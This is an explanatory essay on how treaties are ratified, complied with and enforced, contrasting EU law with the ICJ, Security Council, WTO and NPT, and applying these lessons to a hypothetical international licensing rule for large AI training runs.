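# Treaty Enforcement, European Union Law and the Prospects for a Global Agreement on AI Developers

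## Treaties, compliance and enforcement: the basic terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. States use treaties to draw borders, cut tariffs, limit weapons and protect the ozone layer. Researchers now study what a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might contain. Private companies do most of the work it would regulate, so it would have to change the conduct of firms as well as governments. Whether states would keep it depends on enforcement, meaning what others can do about a state that breaks it. Enforcement is weak in most of international law but unusually strong inside the European Union (EU).

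### How a treaty reaches a company

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the basic rules. A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First, its representative signs the text. If the treaty requires ratification, as most large ones do, the signature does not bind the state, which must then ratify the treaty by formally declaring to the other states that it consents to be bound. Between signing and ratifying, the state's only duty is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes this interval as time for a government to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty will require.

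Once a state has ratified a treaty and the treaty is in force, the state is a "party" and must perform the treaty in good faith. It cannot use its domestic law as an excuse, so it is still in breach if its parliament refuses to pass a statute needed to comply. A state that does not join has no obligations under the treaty. Parties can withdraw on the terms the treaty sets. If the treaty has no withdrawal terms, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice.

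The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. Most of its rules bind the United States anyway, because states already followed them as custom, and custom binds states without a signature. For that reason the International Trade Centre, in its guide *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, calls it arguably one of the few treaties that bind every state. A new treaty on AI would not be based on existing custom, so if the United States or China declined to ratify it, that country would have no new obligations.

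Companies do not ratify treaties, and treaties seldom bind them directly. Dörr (2020), in *Corporate responsibility in (public) international law*, lists the exceptions: rules on mining the deep seabed, some treaties on civil liability, and certain resolutions of the UN Security Council. States can write duties for companies straight into a treaty but rarely do, and Dörr concludes that the direct responsibility of companies under international law has little practical relevance. Treaties usually affect companies through national law. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala compared how six industrial countries, including the United States and Germany, carry out environmental agreements, and found that virtually all such commitments have to become domestic rules before they can affect the firms they target.

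Parella (2023), in *International Law in the Boardroom*, calls this route the "state pathway" and shows that it is not the only one. The study examined the board charters, filings and supplier codes of about twenty large American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Many had built international norms on climate, human rights and development into their governance, even in years when the US government was withdrawing from the agreements concerned. Investors, business partners and campaign groups pressed them to do so. But the results were uneven, and Parella expects compliance to be weaker where the company or the issue is less visible. If every developer has to comply with a treaty, including obscure and unwilling ones, states still need to turn it into law.

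### Four terms and one invented rule

Under a hypothetical treaty with a single rule, each state must license AI training runs above a set amount of computing. A training run is the computation by which a developer produces a model from data, often taking weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The amount of computing is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes. The rule resembles those that researchers discuss. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, a scale that would cover the most advanced models but not smaller projects.

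A state that ratifies this treaty must pass a licensing law. A company that then trains a large model without a licence breaks the national law, and whether the state is complying with the treaty depends on what the state does about the company. If the state never passes the law, it is in breach of the treaty, and the company has done nothing illegal.

**Compliance** is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason for it. **Effectiveness** is the change in behaviour or outcomes that the treaty itself causes. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) explains why compliance is not evidence of effectiveness, though people often treat it that way. For example, the international whaling treaties had nearly perfect compliance for most of their history but changed almost nothing, because they set total catch quotas at roughly the number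 of whales the industry wanted to catch anyway.

States could also comply with the licensing rule without changing what they do. A state with no developer large enough to cross the threshold complies by doing nothing, as does a state that already licensed large runs before the treaty existed. Negotiators could also set the threshold above anything that anyone plans to train, so that every party complies and no company is affected. They may be drawn to this last option because governments write their own treaty obligations, each must consent to the result, and an undemanding standard is an easy way to guarantee them all a good compliance record.

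States can also comply with a treaty by luck. After the Soviet Union broke up, economic collapse in its successor states cut pollution so much that they complied perfectly with many environmental treaties. A long shortage of AI chips would likewise produce compliance with the licensing rule, but only until the shortage ended.

A rule can also have a real effect while many people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. Los Angeles struggled for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act. In the late 1980s it could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days in a year, and by 1999 the estimate was under sixty. The air was much better even though the city was still out of compliance, though Raustiala allows that other causes may have contributed. Likewise, if a state had never licensed a training run and under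 the treaty licenses eight large runs out of ten, it is in breach over the other two, but the treaty has still changed what happens there.

Measuring a rule's effectiveness requires estimating what would have happened without it. Occasionally a government removes a rule and the effect can be observed. In the 1990s Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably, and within months the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent, most of them from out of state. The old limit had evidently slowed a few drivers considerably but had little effect on most. Treaties seldom allow such a clear comparison, and a compliance rate alone is weak evidence that a treaty works.

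**Verification** is finding out whether a party is keeping the rules. Baker and colleagues divide it into checking that a country used its declared computing as it claimed, and checking that it has no large undeclared computing. Under the licensing rule, the first check would compare a developer's licence application with what its chips did, and the second would look for undeclared data centres. Possible tools include security features in the chips, sensors that record power use, interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and espionage. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but those that rely on hardware need much more research before they could stop a determined state from evading them.

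Nobody checked compliance with the whaling treaties, and evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data and may have far exceeded its quotas. Part of the treaties' nearly perfect compliance record was therefore false. With AI, distrust could be a problem before any treaty exists, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, states may refuse to limit their own AI development at all if they cannot trust rivals to do the same.

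**Enforcement** means compelling a party that breaks a rule to comply, or penalizing it for the breach. It comes after verification. Suppose inspectors find an unlicensed training run in a ratifying state and publish the evidence, and the government disputes the findings, or admits them and carries on. The breach is now public, but the state has faced no penalty. Other parties may protest, restrict trade, or decide that they need the country's chips and goodwill more than the rule.

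Research on AI agreements has focused more on detecting violations than on responding to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to cheat and examines how others would detect this, but leaves the response out of scope. This limit is reasonable, since nobody can respond to a breach they do not know about. Drafters can narrow the gap between detection and response somewhat by making it a breach to turn inspectors away, as Baker and colleagues suggest. A state that hides its data centres from inspectors would then clearly be in breach, but someone would still have to respond.

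Legal scholars define enforcement differently. Röben, in *The Enforcement Authority of International Institutions*, includes any public action meant to prevent or respond to a violation. This ranges from persuasion, where a state files reports and an international body discusses them and publishes its findings, through technical and financial help and liability for damage, to sanctions that add new duties or take away a state's rights. The narrower meaning excludes persuasion and assistance. They may well improve compliance, but a government that ignores them loses little beyond some prestige.

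Imperfect enforcement does not stop rules from being law, though critics sometimes conclude that international law is not really law because nothing forces states to obey it. *The Enforcement Critique and Its Selective Application to International Law* notes that American police cleared about half of reported major crimes or fewer between 2021 and early 2026, yet nobody infers that the United States has no criminal law. The article concedes that there is still a practical difference, since a burglary victim can call on an authority with power over the burglar, while international law has no fully central authority of that sort.

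### The European Union

The EU comes closest to being an exception. Its 27 member states created it by treaty and remain separate countries with their own governments, parliaments and armies, but they have given common institutions power over themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and monitors how member states apply them. It can take a member state to the Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, and the court can impose fines. However, national courts apply most EU law, in everyday disputes where individuals and companies can often rely on it directly, which lawyers call direct effect.

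Two forms of EU legislation matter most here. A *regulation* applies in full across the Union as it stands. A *directive* sets a goal and leaves each member state to write its own law to reach it. The European Union's *Types of legislation* gives an example of each. A regulation ended extra charges for using a mobile phone in another EU country, and a directive required member states to reduce certain single-use plastics. The EU sometimes uses both at once, as it did when it adopted the international banking standards known as Basel III through one regulation and one directive, described in *EU legislation* by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The EU's AI Act is a regulation.

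If the licensing rule were an EU regulation, it could require developers to hold a licence from the day it took effect, even if no national parliament had passed a licensing law. As a directive, it would normally reach developers through 27 national laws, some of which might be late or badly drafted. An ordinary treaty is closer to a directive in this respect, but there is usually no equivalent of the European Commission to pursue states that are late.

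The EU is easy to confuse with the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation founded in 1949, with 46 member states and its seat in Strasbourg. The similarly named European Council is an EU body in which the leaders of the member states set the Union's general direction. The European Convention on Human Rights and the European Court of Human Rights belong to the Council of Europe. The Court's judgments bind the states concerned, and member governments, meeting as the Committee of Ministers, monitor whether states carry them out. The Council of Europe has produced more than 200 treaties, including what it describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. That treaty and the EU's AI Act come from different bodies and have different means of enforcement.

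### Where the developers are

Few of the companies that an AI treaty would need to reach are based in the EU. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, counts each year's notable AI models using a list that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand. For 2025 it attributes 50 models to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. France is the only EU country in the comparison. Epoch AI chooses models for their technical advances, historical significance or citations, so the list is not exhaustive, but the gap is too wide for the selection to explain.

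Companies produced more than nine in ten of these models, and a few produced a large share. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7 and Elon Musk's xAI 5; all four are American. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek released 11 and 4 respectively.

For the hypothetical licensing rule, the American and Chinese governments matter far more than any others. Neither country belongs to the EU, so neither government answers to the Commission or the Court of Justice. EU law can put conditions on American and Chinese companies that do business in Europe, but it cannot oblige either government to license the models those companies train at home. Only an agreement that both countries had joined could do that, and its value would depend partly on what happened if one of them broke it. Could states in general enforce such an agreement the way the EU enforces its own law?

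## How states enforce obligations against one another

A state has no equivalent of the European Commission to turn to when it wants another state to keep a treaty. It can sue, if the other state has agreed to be sued, or ask the UN Security Council to act. It can also retaliate alone or join other states in denying the violator something it values. The effectiveness of these measures depends heavily on which state broke the treaty, and a state that dislikes the consequences can often leave the treaty.

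### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN's principal court. It hears disputes between states, and its judgments bind the states in the case. The Court can decide a dispute only when both sides have consented. All 193 UN members are parties to its Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers, but joining the Statute does not by itself count as consent.

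States often consent to the Court's jurisdiction through a clause in another treaty. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, mention hundreds of treaties that send disputes about their own application to the Court. One is the Genocide Convention, which allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya. A state can also file a standing declaration under the optional clause, accepting the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. Iceland filed one in February 2026, and Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, puts the total at seventy-five, under two-fifths of UN members. Otherwise, two states can refer a particular dispute to the Court by special agreement. According to a handbook from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), one state can also file a case and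 the other can then accept the Court's jurisdiction.

States can hedge their consent. The United States and China both joined the Genocide Convention but opted out of its disputes clause, so no state can sue them under it without their consent. Neither has an optional-clause declaration. States that do make declarations can attach exceptions, and Canada reserved the right to change its exceptions at any time with immediate effect, according to the text in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. In August 2023 Canada added a requirement that any state planning to sue it give six months' written notice, which would give it time to exclude the case before it is filed. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls the combined result of Canada's exceptions an effective withdrawal.

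An AI treaty could name the International Court of Justice as the place to settle disputes. Negotiators would have to forbid parties from opting out of that clause, and the United States and China would have to ratify the treaty on those terms.

States have mostly obeyed the Court's final judgments. Garay and colleagues cite a 2004 study by the legal scholar Constanze Schulte, who found open and deliberate defiance in only four cases. Another scholar, Colter Paulson, found full compliance with 80 percent of decisions between 1946 and 1987 and 60 percent between 1987 and 2004. These figures probably overstate the Court's power to secure compliance, because a government that agrees to litigate a dispute has often decided that it can accept losing.

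The record is worse for provisional measures, the binding orders the Court issues while a case is pending. By 2023 states were complying with about half of them. Garay and colleagues describe orders that Myanmar, Russia and Israel largely ignored, including the March 2022 order that Russia suspend its military operations in Ukraine. All three cases rested on the Genocide Convention, which each state had joined decades before its dispute arose. Governments joining an AI treaty would likewise consent to being sued long before they knew what the claims might be.

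### The Security Council and the veto

The Court cannot enforce its own judgments. The United Nations Charter gives that task to the Security Council. Under Article 94(2), if a state fails to carry out a judgment, the other party to the case may ask the Council for help, and the Council may recommend or order measures "if it deems necessary". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers provisional measures or only final judgments (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision.

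In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for arming and training the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and for laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua relied partly on the optional clause. Three days before the suit, the United States had tried to change its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction under that clause, so as to exclude disputes with Central American states. The Court held that the change came too late, because the declaration required six months' notice, and went on to hear the case. The United States stopped taking part and ended its declaration.

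On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs. It ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation. The United States rejected the judgment, and Nicaragua went to the Security Council. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986* records an American veto on 31 July, with eleven votes in favour, one against and three abstentions. That autumn Nicaragua's ambassador, Astorga (1986), expressly relied on Article 94 in *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua* to request an emergency meeting about American non-compliance. The new draft resolution called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment, according to *S/18428*, a page by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. The draft contained no sanctions.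 The United States vetoed it on 28 October, by the same count.

The United States could vote on its own case because, on the usual reading, the Charter does not require a party to a dispute to abstain from votes under Article 94. The duty to abstain applies when the Council recommends ways to settle a dispute peacefully, which a different chapter of the Charter covers. Britain abstained for this reason in 1947, when the Council recommended that it and Albania take their dispute to the Court, according to Security Council Report's *January 2017 Monthly Forecast* (2017).

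The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, also called for compliance, but it could not compel the United States to pay. In 1990 Nicaraguan voters replaced the Sandinistas with a government on better terms with Washington. The new government dropped the case the following year without having received any compensation.

The UN Security Council has never used its power under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Security Council Report (2026) expects the veto to survive in its current form for the foreseeable future, because all the permanent members would have to ratify any amendment. The two countries that produce most of the notable AI models both have a veto. If either let a company train a model in breach of a treaty, it could block any Council response.

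### Retaliation and suspension

States that cannot get help from an institution fall back on self-help. The mildest form is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, such as cutting aid or refusing to sell AI chips that no treaty requires the state to supply. A stronger form is the countermeasure, an act that would normally be illegal but that the injured state may take because the other state broke the law first. Garay and colleagues list frozen funds, import bans and withdrawn landing rights as past examples.

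The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). These Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily as a statement of existing law. Suppose, for example, that state B lets a company complete a large training run without the licence that the hypothetical AI treaty requires. In response, state A considers suspending the landing rights that an aviation treaty gives to B's airlines.

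A must first call on B to comply, then tell B what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. A may act only to bring B back into compliance, not to punish it. As far as possible, A should choose a reversible measure, and it must stop once B complies. The measure must be proportionate to the injury. A may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with B's diplomats. If B has ended the breach and a court that can bind both states is hearing the dispute, A must generally wait for the court.

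Some of these conditions would be awkward to apply to AI. The training run may have caused A no measurable harm, because the danger lies in what the model might do later, so it is hard to say what response would be proportionate. It is also unclear how B could return to compliance once the model exists. B could order the company to delete it, but A would struggle to confirm that no copy survived. A also acts at its own risk, because it will have broken the aviation agreement if it turns out that B had complied with the treaty.

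The Articles also reserve countermeasures for injured states, and an unlicensed training run might not injure any particular state. They make an exception for obligations so interdependent that a breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example. An AI treaty would arguably qualify if each state limited its own development only because its rivals did too, but a treaty that merely set common safety standards probably would not.

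When a breach harms a collective interest, the Articles let uninjured states demand that it stop. They leave open whether those states may also take countermeasures, and the question is disputed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western states that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves, and some scholars justify the freeze as a collective countermeasure.

Garay and colleagues want to extend this right to ICJ judgments. They argue that the UN Charter bans war and offers the Court as a peaceful alternative, so a state that ignores a judgment harms an interest that all states share, and any state may respond. One objection is that Article 94 already assigns enforcement to the Security Council, a route the US Supreme Court has called the sole remedy. They reply that Article 94 provides that the Council "may" act, which does not rule out action by others. Another objection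 is that the proposal would lead to chaos. They answer that states would have to wait for a judgment, avoid force and keep their response proportionate.

Their argument is less convincing on how much pressure countermeasures would produce. They call the injury to the Court significant when arguing for a right to respond, but when answering the fear of chaos they call the injury to other states relatively mild and conclude that it would justify only modest countermeasures. A government willing to defy the Court would probably put up with those.

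States can also respond by suspending or ending the broken treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this after a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured party may suspend or end it. If it has more, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, either for the violator alone or for everyone. A state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator without the others' agreement. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any party except the violator may suspend its own performance.

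Suspension protects a state from being the only one complying with a treaty, but it can also end the treaty. In February 2019 the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement with Moscow that banned a class of ground-launched missiles, saying Russia had deployed one. Russia denied this and also suspended the treaty, which had ended by August. If the parties to an AI treaty suspended it over one unlicensed training run, they would be free to allow many more.

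### Exclusion from benefits

Many treaties specify in advance the response to a breach. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that international law is enforced mainly in this way, usually by denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation, which they call outcasting.

Hathaway and Shapiro developed the idea in reply to the claim that international law is not law because nobody enforces it. In their view, the claim is modeled on the modern state, where the legal system's own officials use force against people who disobey. They accept, for the sake of argument, that law needs enforcement, but deny that it needs police. Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no police, and private individuals enforced sentences of outlawry, mainly by shutting the outlaw out of society. The medieval Church excluded offenders from the sacraments. If those were legal systems, a legal system can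 enforce its law without force and can leave enforcement to people outside its institutions.

International organisations penalise states themselves or order other states to do so. The World Health Organization can suspend the vote of a member that does not pay its dues. In the early 1990s the Security Council ordered all states to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions on Libya.

Hathaway and Shapiro's account of enforcement is a good answer to the claim that law requires police, but it does not show that the enforcement is strong. They even count public criticism of a state's human rights record as enforcement, if a treaty provides for it, because criticism denies the state the respect that other members enjoy. Their definition is so broad that a measure can count as enforcement even if a government would barely notice it.

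The strength of a penalty depends on what the violator stands to lose. Treaties that protect a shared good are hard to enforce by retaliating in kind, because a state cannot sensibly answer a neighbour's pollution by polluting more. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, instead lets parties suspend a violator's right to trade in those chemicals. An AI treaty would need a similar penalty, because answering one unlicensed training run with another would defeat the treaty's purpose.

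Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that exclusion has limits. It has little effect on a state that has already cut itself off, as Myanmar's military rulers largely had when Hathaway and Shapiro were writing. It also depends on detecting the breach. Those who impose it lose the benefits of cooperation too, and lose most when the violator contributes most, so they may find it easier to overlook a powerful state's breach. Too much exclusion can destroy the cooperation it is supposed to protect. Some exclusions must also be enforced physically. If a crew ignores a port authority's order forbidding an unsafe oil tanker to sail, someone has to stop the ship.

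### How the World Trade Organization authorises retaliation

Hathaway and Shapiro's main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members agree to limit tariffs and other barriers to trade. Treaties have a comparatively good record in this field. The WTO decides whether a member has broken the rules and, if so, how far the member that complained may retaliate, but it does not punish violators itself.

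Brazil's case against the United States shows how a WTO dispute begins. The United States had imposed an extra duty of 25 percent on most Brazilian goods after one investigation, and another of 12.5 percent after a second. Brazil first had to request consultations, which the two governments held on 25 September 2026 without reaching a settlement. Brazil then asked for a panel, usually three specialists who act as judges. Such requests go to the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members. The United States objected at the committee's meeting on 24 November, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A government can block a panel this way only once. If Brazil repeats the request, the committee must set up the panel unless every member, including Brazil, agrees not to.

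Trade lawyers call this rule negative consensus, and it makes the system unusually strong. In most international bodies one objection can stop a decision, but here stopping it takes a unanimous vote, including the vote of the state that wants the decision, so in practice the decision always goes through. *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), from the American trade office (USTR), notes that the rule also covers the panel's report, which the committee adopts unless a party appeals first. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing court with seven seats. Three of its members hear each case and review the panel's legal conclusions, and the committee also adopts the result by negative consensus.

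A state that loses has a reasonable period to change its policy, normally no more than fifteen months. If the two sides disagree on whether it has done enough, another panel decides. If the loser has not done enough, the two sides try to agree on compensation, and if they cannot, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate. An arbitrator can limit the retaliation to the value of the trade benefits the winner is losing. The winner then usually raises tariffs on the loser's goods. If that would be ineffective, it may suspend other obligations, such as protection for the loser's copyrights and patents.

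WTO penalties are not retroactive, so a government can break a rule, litigate for years and avoid any penalty by changing course just before retaliation begins.

The system also works poorly for small countries. Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year of its intellectual property obligations to the United States. That was a small fraction of what Antigua had asked for, and by 2011 it had not used the right. Hathaway and Shapiro point out that Antigua bought 58 percent of its imports from the United States and depended on it for regional security, so it had far more to lose from a quarrel than the United States did.

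### The empty Appellate Body

Appellate Body members are appointed by ordinary consensus rather than negative consensus, so a single WTO member can block an appointment. In the late 2010s the United States began blocking all of them. By December 2019 the body had fewer than the three members it needs to hear a case, and all seven seats are now vacant. The policy has continued through changes of government in Washington, and Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse it.

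The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never negotiated. In October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Most other members want the body restored. On 24 November, Colombia presented a proposal on behalf of 132 members to start filling the seats, and the United States blocked it for the 102nd time. Colombia argued that members have a legal duty to fill vacancies as they arise. The United States replied that it could not accept a fully working Appellate Body during talks on reform.

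In the meantime, any state that loses before a panel can halt the case by appealing. Because nobody is there to hear the appeal, the committee cannot adopt the panel's report, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The Wikipedia article *Appellate Body* cites a WTO count of 32 such appeals by April 2025.

The United States has used the tactic too. On 30 January 2026, in a case brought by China, a panel ruled that the Inflation Reduction Act's bonus tax credits for American-made content broke trade rules. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). On 24 February, it also blocked the proposal to fill the body's seats for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

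Some WTO members, including the EU, China and Brazil, have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead of the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear them. The United States has not joined this agreement, so if Brazil wins its panel case, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body. Brazil would then have to settle, wait, or retaliate without the WTO's permission. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it could retaliate in that situation, although it forbids its own member states to retaliate against one another.

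WTO members have been discussing reform for years, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) covers the current talks from 2022. Ministers discussed it in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. A later two-day meeting of the General Council produced no decisions on it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. One idea members discussed in October would make panel reports final, which would eliminate all appeals, including appeals into the void.

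WTO panels still hear disputes, and some governments use their reports to negotiate. China and Türkiye, for example, have asked the WTO to delay its decision on a July report about Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles while they try to settle. But the WTO can no longer guarantee that a state with a good case will obtain the right to retaliate. A single powerful member caused this by withholding its consent to appointments. An AI treaty would carry the same risk if it let one party block the choice of judges or inspectors.

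### Leaving the treaty

A state can also avoid enforcement by withdrawing. Many treaties allow this, partly because governments would otherwise hesitate to join. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe those events.

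North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1992 it admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors.

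That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

The other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, and the Council took no action. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for its earlier breaches. But North Korea denied that it still had any duty to accept inspections, and it kept the reactor, the plutonium and the expertise it had built up as a member. A state that left an AI treaty would similarly keep its chips and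 the models it had trained.

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Within a week the Security Council imposed sanctions, using its general power under the UN Charter to respond to threats to peace. That power did not depend on the treaty North Korea had left, and no permanent member objected. The Council tightened the sanctions several times over the next eleven years, and they cut deeply into North Korea's trade. North Korea carried out five more tests in that period and still has its weapons. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored whether states were applying the sanctions.

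## Whether treaties work without strong enforcement

States might comply with most treaties even though nobody can force them to, which would make weak enforcement a smaller problem than cases like North Korea suggest. Two groups of researchers have debated this since the early 1990s. The management school holds that most breaches happen because rules are unclear or states lack the means to comply, so states need help more than punishment. The enforcement school replies that states comply because most treaties require little of them, and that a more demanding treaty would need stronger penalties.

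### The case for managing compliance

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials are short of time, so they usually follow an agreed rule instead of reconsidering whether it serves their interests. States also help to write the treaties they join, often over many years, and can refuse terms that do not suit them. And officials, like most people, feel they ought to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes call this an assumption because they doubt that anyone can measure compliance in general. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no obvious way to weigh the borders it respected against the ones it crossed.

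In their account, governments seldom break treaties deliberately, and many apparent breaches come from unclear wording. For example, world trade rules banned import quotas. When American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers therefore arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". The United States had not imposed a quota itself, so it was debatable whether it had broken the rule.

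Other breaches happen because states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. The problem is worse when a treaty is meant to change private conduct. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut industrial pollution it must write regulations, hire experts and inspect factories. Even rich states fail at this. Iraq bought supplies for its nuclear programme from the United States and West Germany, although both governments controlled such exports.

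Time matters too, because a state may need years to change its industry, and a snapshot taken early will show it in breach.

The hypothetical licensing rule for AI would raise all these difficulties. Negotiators would have to decide whether a developer that splits one training run across several data centres needs one licence or several. Some states would have nobody qualified to judge an application, and a new licensing office would take time to set up. A state could break the rule for any of these reasons without meaning to cheat.

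Chayes and Chayes think that sanctions do little to solve such problems, and that states rarely use them because they are costly and hard to organise and may not work. The management school prefers better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. It also accepts some non-compliance, much as police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit.

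Chayes and Chayes give the example of a radar station that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. This one was 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet government said that it tracked objects in space. The United States disputed this for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes take this as evidence that a treaty can survive a serious violation. But the United States had also linked the radar to progress on later arms agreements, which gave the Soviet government a reason to comply beyond the treaty itself.

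The management school's explanations also do not fit every breach. Some parties to the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a treaty on air pollution, missed their targets even though the treaty was clearly worded, the parties never disagreed about what it meant, and they had enough time to meet their obligations. Parties with greater political capacity did not comply any better.

### Why deeper treaties may need stronger penalties

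Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but doubt that this is much evidence about the need for enforcement. They compare treaties to school concerts. An orchestra that rehearses less may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break, so compliance may be high even when enforcement is weak.

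Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States usually have more to gain from cheating on a deep treaty while the others comply. Cheating benefits a state when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the other parties to an AI treaty could credibly impose losses of $40 billion on a state that broke it, and had a 50% chance of detecting the breach. The expected loss from cheating would be $20 billion. A shallow treaty might require licences only for training runs larger than almost anyone plans, so that cheating would be worth $5 billion. A deep treaty might forbid the largest runs altogether, so that cheating would be worth $60 billion, well above the expected loss.

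| Treaty | Gain from cheating | Expected loss, 50% detection | Expected loss, certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | $5 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Deep | $60 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |

A state that reasons this way complies with the shallow treaty and breaks the deep one. Better inspections alone would not save the deep treaty, because the gain from cheating exceeds the penalty even when detection is certain. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to exceed $60 billion if the other parties caught every breach, or $120 billion if they caught only half. Someone who studied only the shallow treaty would see full compliance and no penalties, and might conclude that penalties are unnecessary.

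Chayes and Chayes could object that a government caught cheating loses other states' trust. The $40 billion should include that loss. The disagreement is then about how large the loss is, which probably varies a great deal between governments.

Downs and colleagues make the same argument with a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. If one cheats on an agreed cut, the other responds by temporarily raising its own tariffs. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs only two periods of this punishment to hold. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even if the punishment is permanent, the largest cut the treaty can sustain is about 37 percent, though the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions. The limit exists because the only punishment in the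 model is the end of cooperation. To sustain deeper cuts, the parties would have to threaten something else that the cheater values.

To deter violations in this model, a penalty must match what the violator gains, regardless of the harm to others. But international law requires countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury, so a lawful response to an unlicensed training run could be too small to deter it.

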